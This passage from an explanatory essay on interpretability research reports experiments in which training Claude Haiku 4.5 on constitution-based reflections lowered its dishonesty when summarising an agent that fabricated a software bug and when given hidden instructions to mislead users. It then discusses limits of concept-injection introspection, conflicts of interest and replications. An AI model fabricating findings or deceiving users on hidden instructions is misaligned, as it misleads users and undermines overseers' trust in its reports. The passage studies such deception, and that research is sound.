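If the states behind a model's reports also guide its behaviour, changing what it would say about a situation should change what it does in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5.

1. They stopped the model partway through tasks and inserted a question, such as one asking for the most honest thing it could do at that point.
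2. They had the model write a reflection, using principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
3. They removed the principles from the prompt and trained the model to produce the reflection without them. The training covered only the reflection, not the work before it.
4. They tested the model on other tasks without interrupting it or asking it to reflect.

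In one test, the model had to summarise the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and then fabricated one. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real. In another, the model was given a professional role with hidden instructions to mislead the user, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

After training, the lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly" before the model replied. The experimenters removed the directions for these words from both versions of the model to see whether they caused the improvement:

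| Test | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the fabrication test, the trained model's advantage shrank from 0.18 to 0.03, so these directions account for nearly all of it. The second test is less clear, because removing the words made the untrained model more deceptive too, and the trained model's advantage fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the advantage in that test must depend on something else.

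The experiment suggests that, at least after this training, the principles a model would state if asked and its behaviour when nobody asks partly share a cause. It doesn't show that the model's statements about itself before the training were accurate, because the training changed the statements and the behaviour together.

### Missed detections, artificial states and interested researchers

A method that misses most injections makes denials nearly useless. Suppose a model detects 20% of injections, never raises a false alarm, and receives an injection in half of all trials. When it says no, the probability that an injection took place is still

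(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

A "yes" would be conclusive in this example only because there are no false alarms. We can't rule out false alarms when the question is about opinions, since the assistant may have learned to claim a view because users like it.

The injections are also artificial. Models never encounter them in training, and Lindsey acknowledges that they may misrepresent what a model can do in ordinary use. The "BUT" result avoids this problem because Gurnee and colleagues read the network's state without adding anything to it. However, they wrote the choice into the model's turn, and their reading depends on a lens that can identify only single tokens and sometimes produces lists that make no sense.

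Anthropic's researchers ran the Claude experiments on their own company's models, whose weights outsiders cannot examine. The company has a commercial interest in how people see Claude, and its researchers chose which findings to present. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* argues that such large releases blur research with publicity and are hard for critics to answer in time. Its main objection is to using the lens to track consciousness, a separate question from whether a model can report a preference.

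Outside work reduces this concern for some of the results. Lederman and Mahowald found injection effects in open models, as did Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, though the models were less able to identify the injected concept than Lindsey's best examples suggest. Anthropic has released code for the lens and a demonstration on open models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core claims about the workspace on Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited him to write, he is persuaded that models have this kind of working memory, but he is not persuaded by every detail. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. The "BUT" experiment needs its own replication, ideally on an open model whose preferences outsiders can measure and change.
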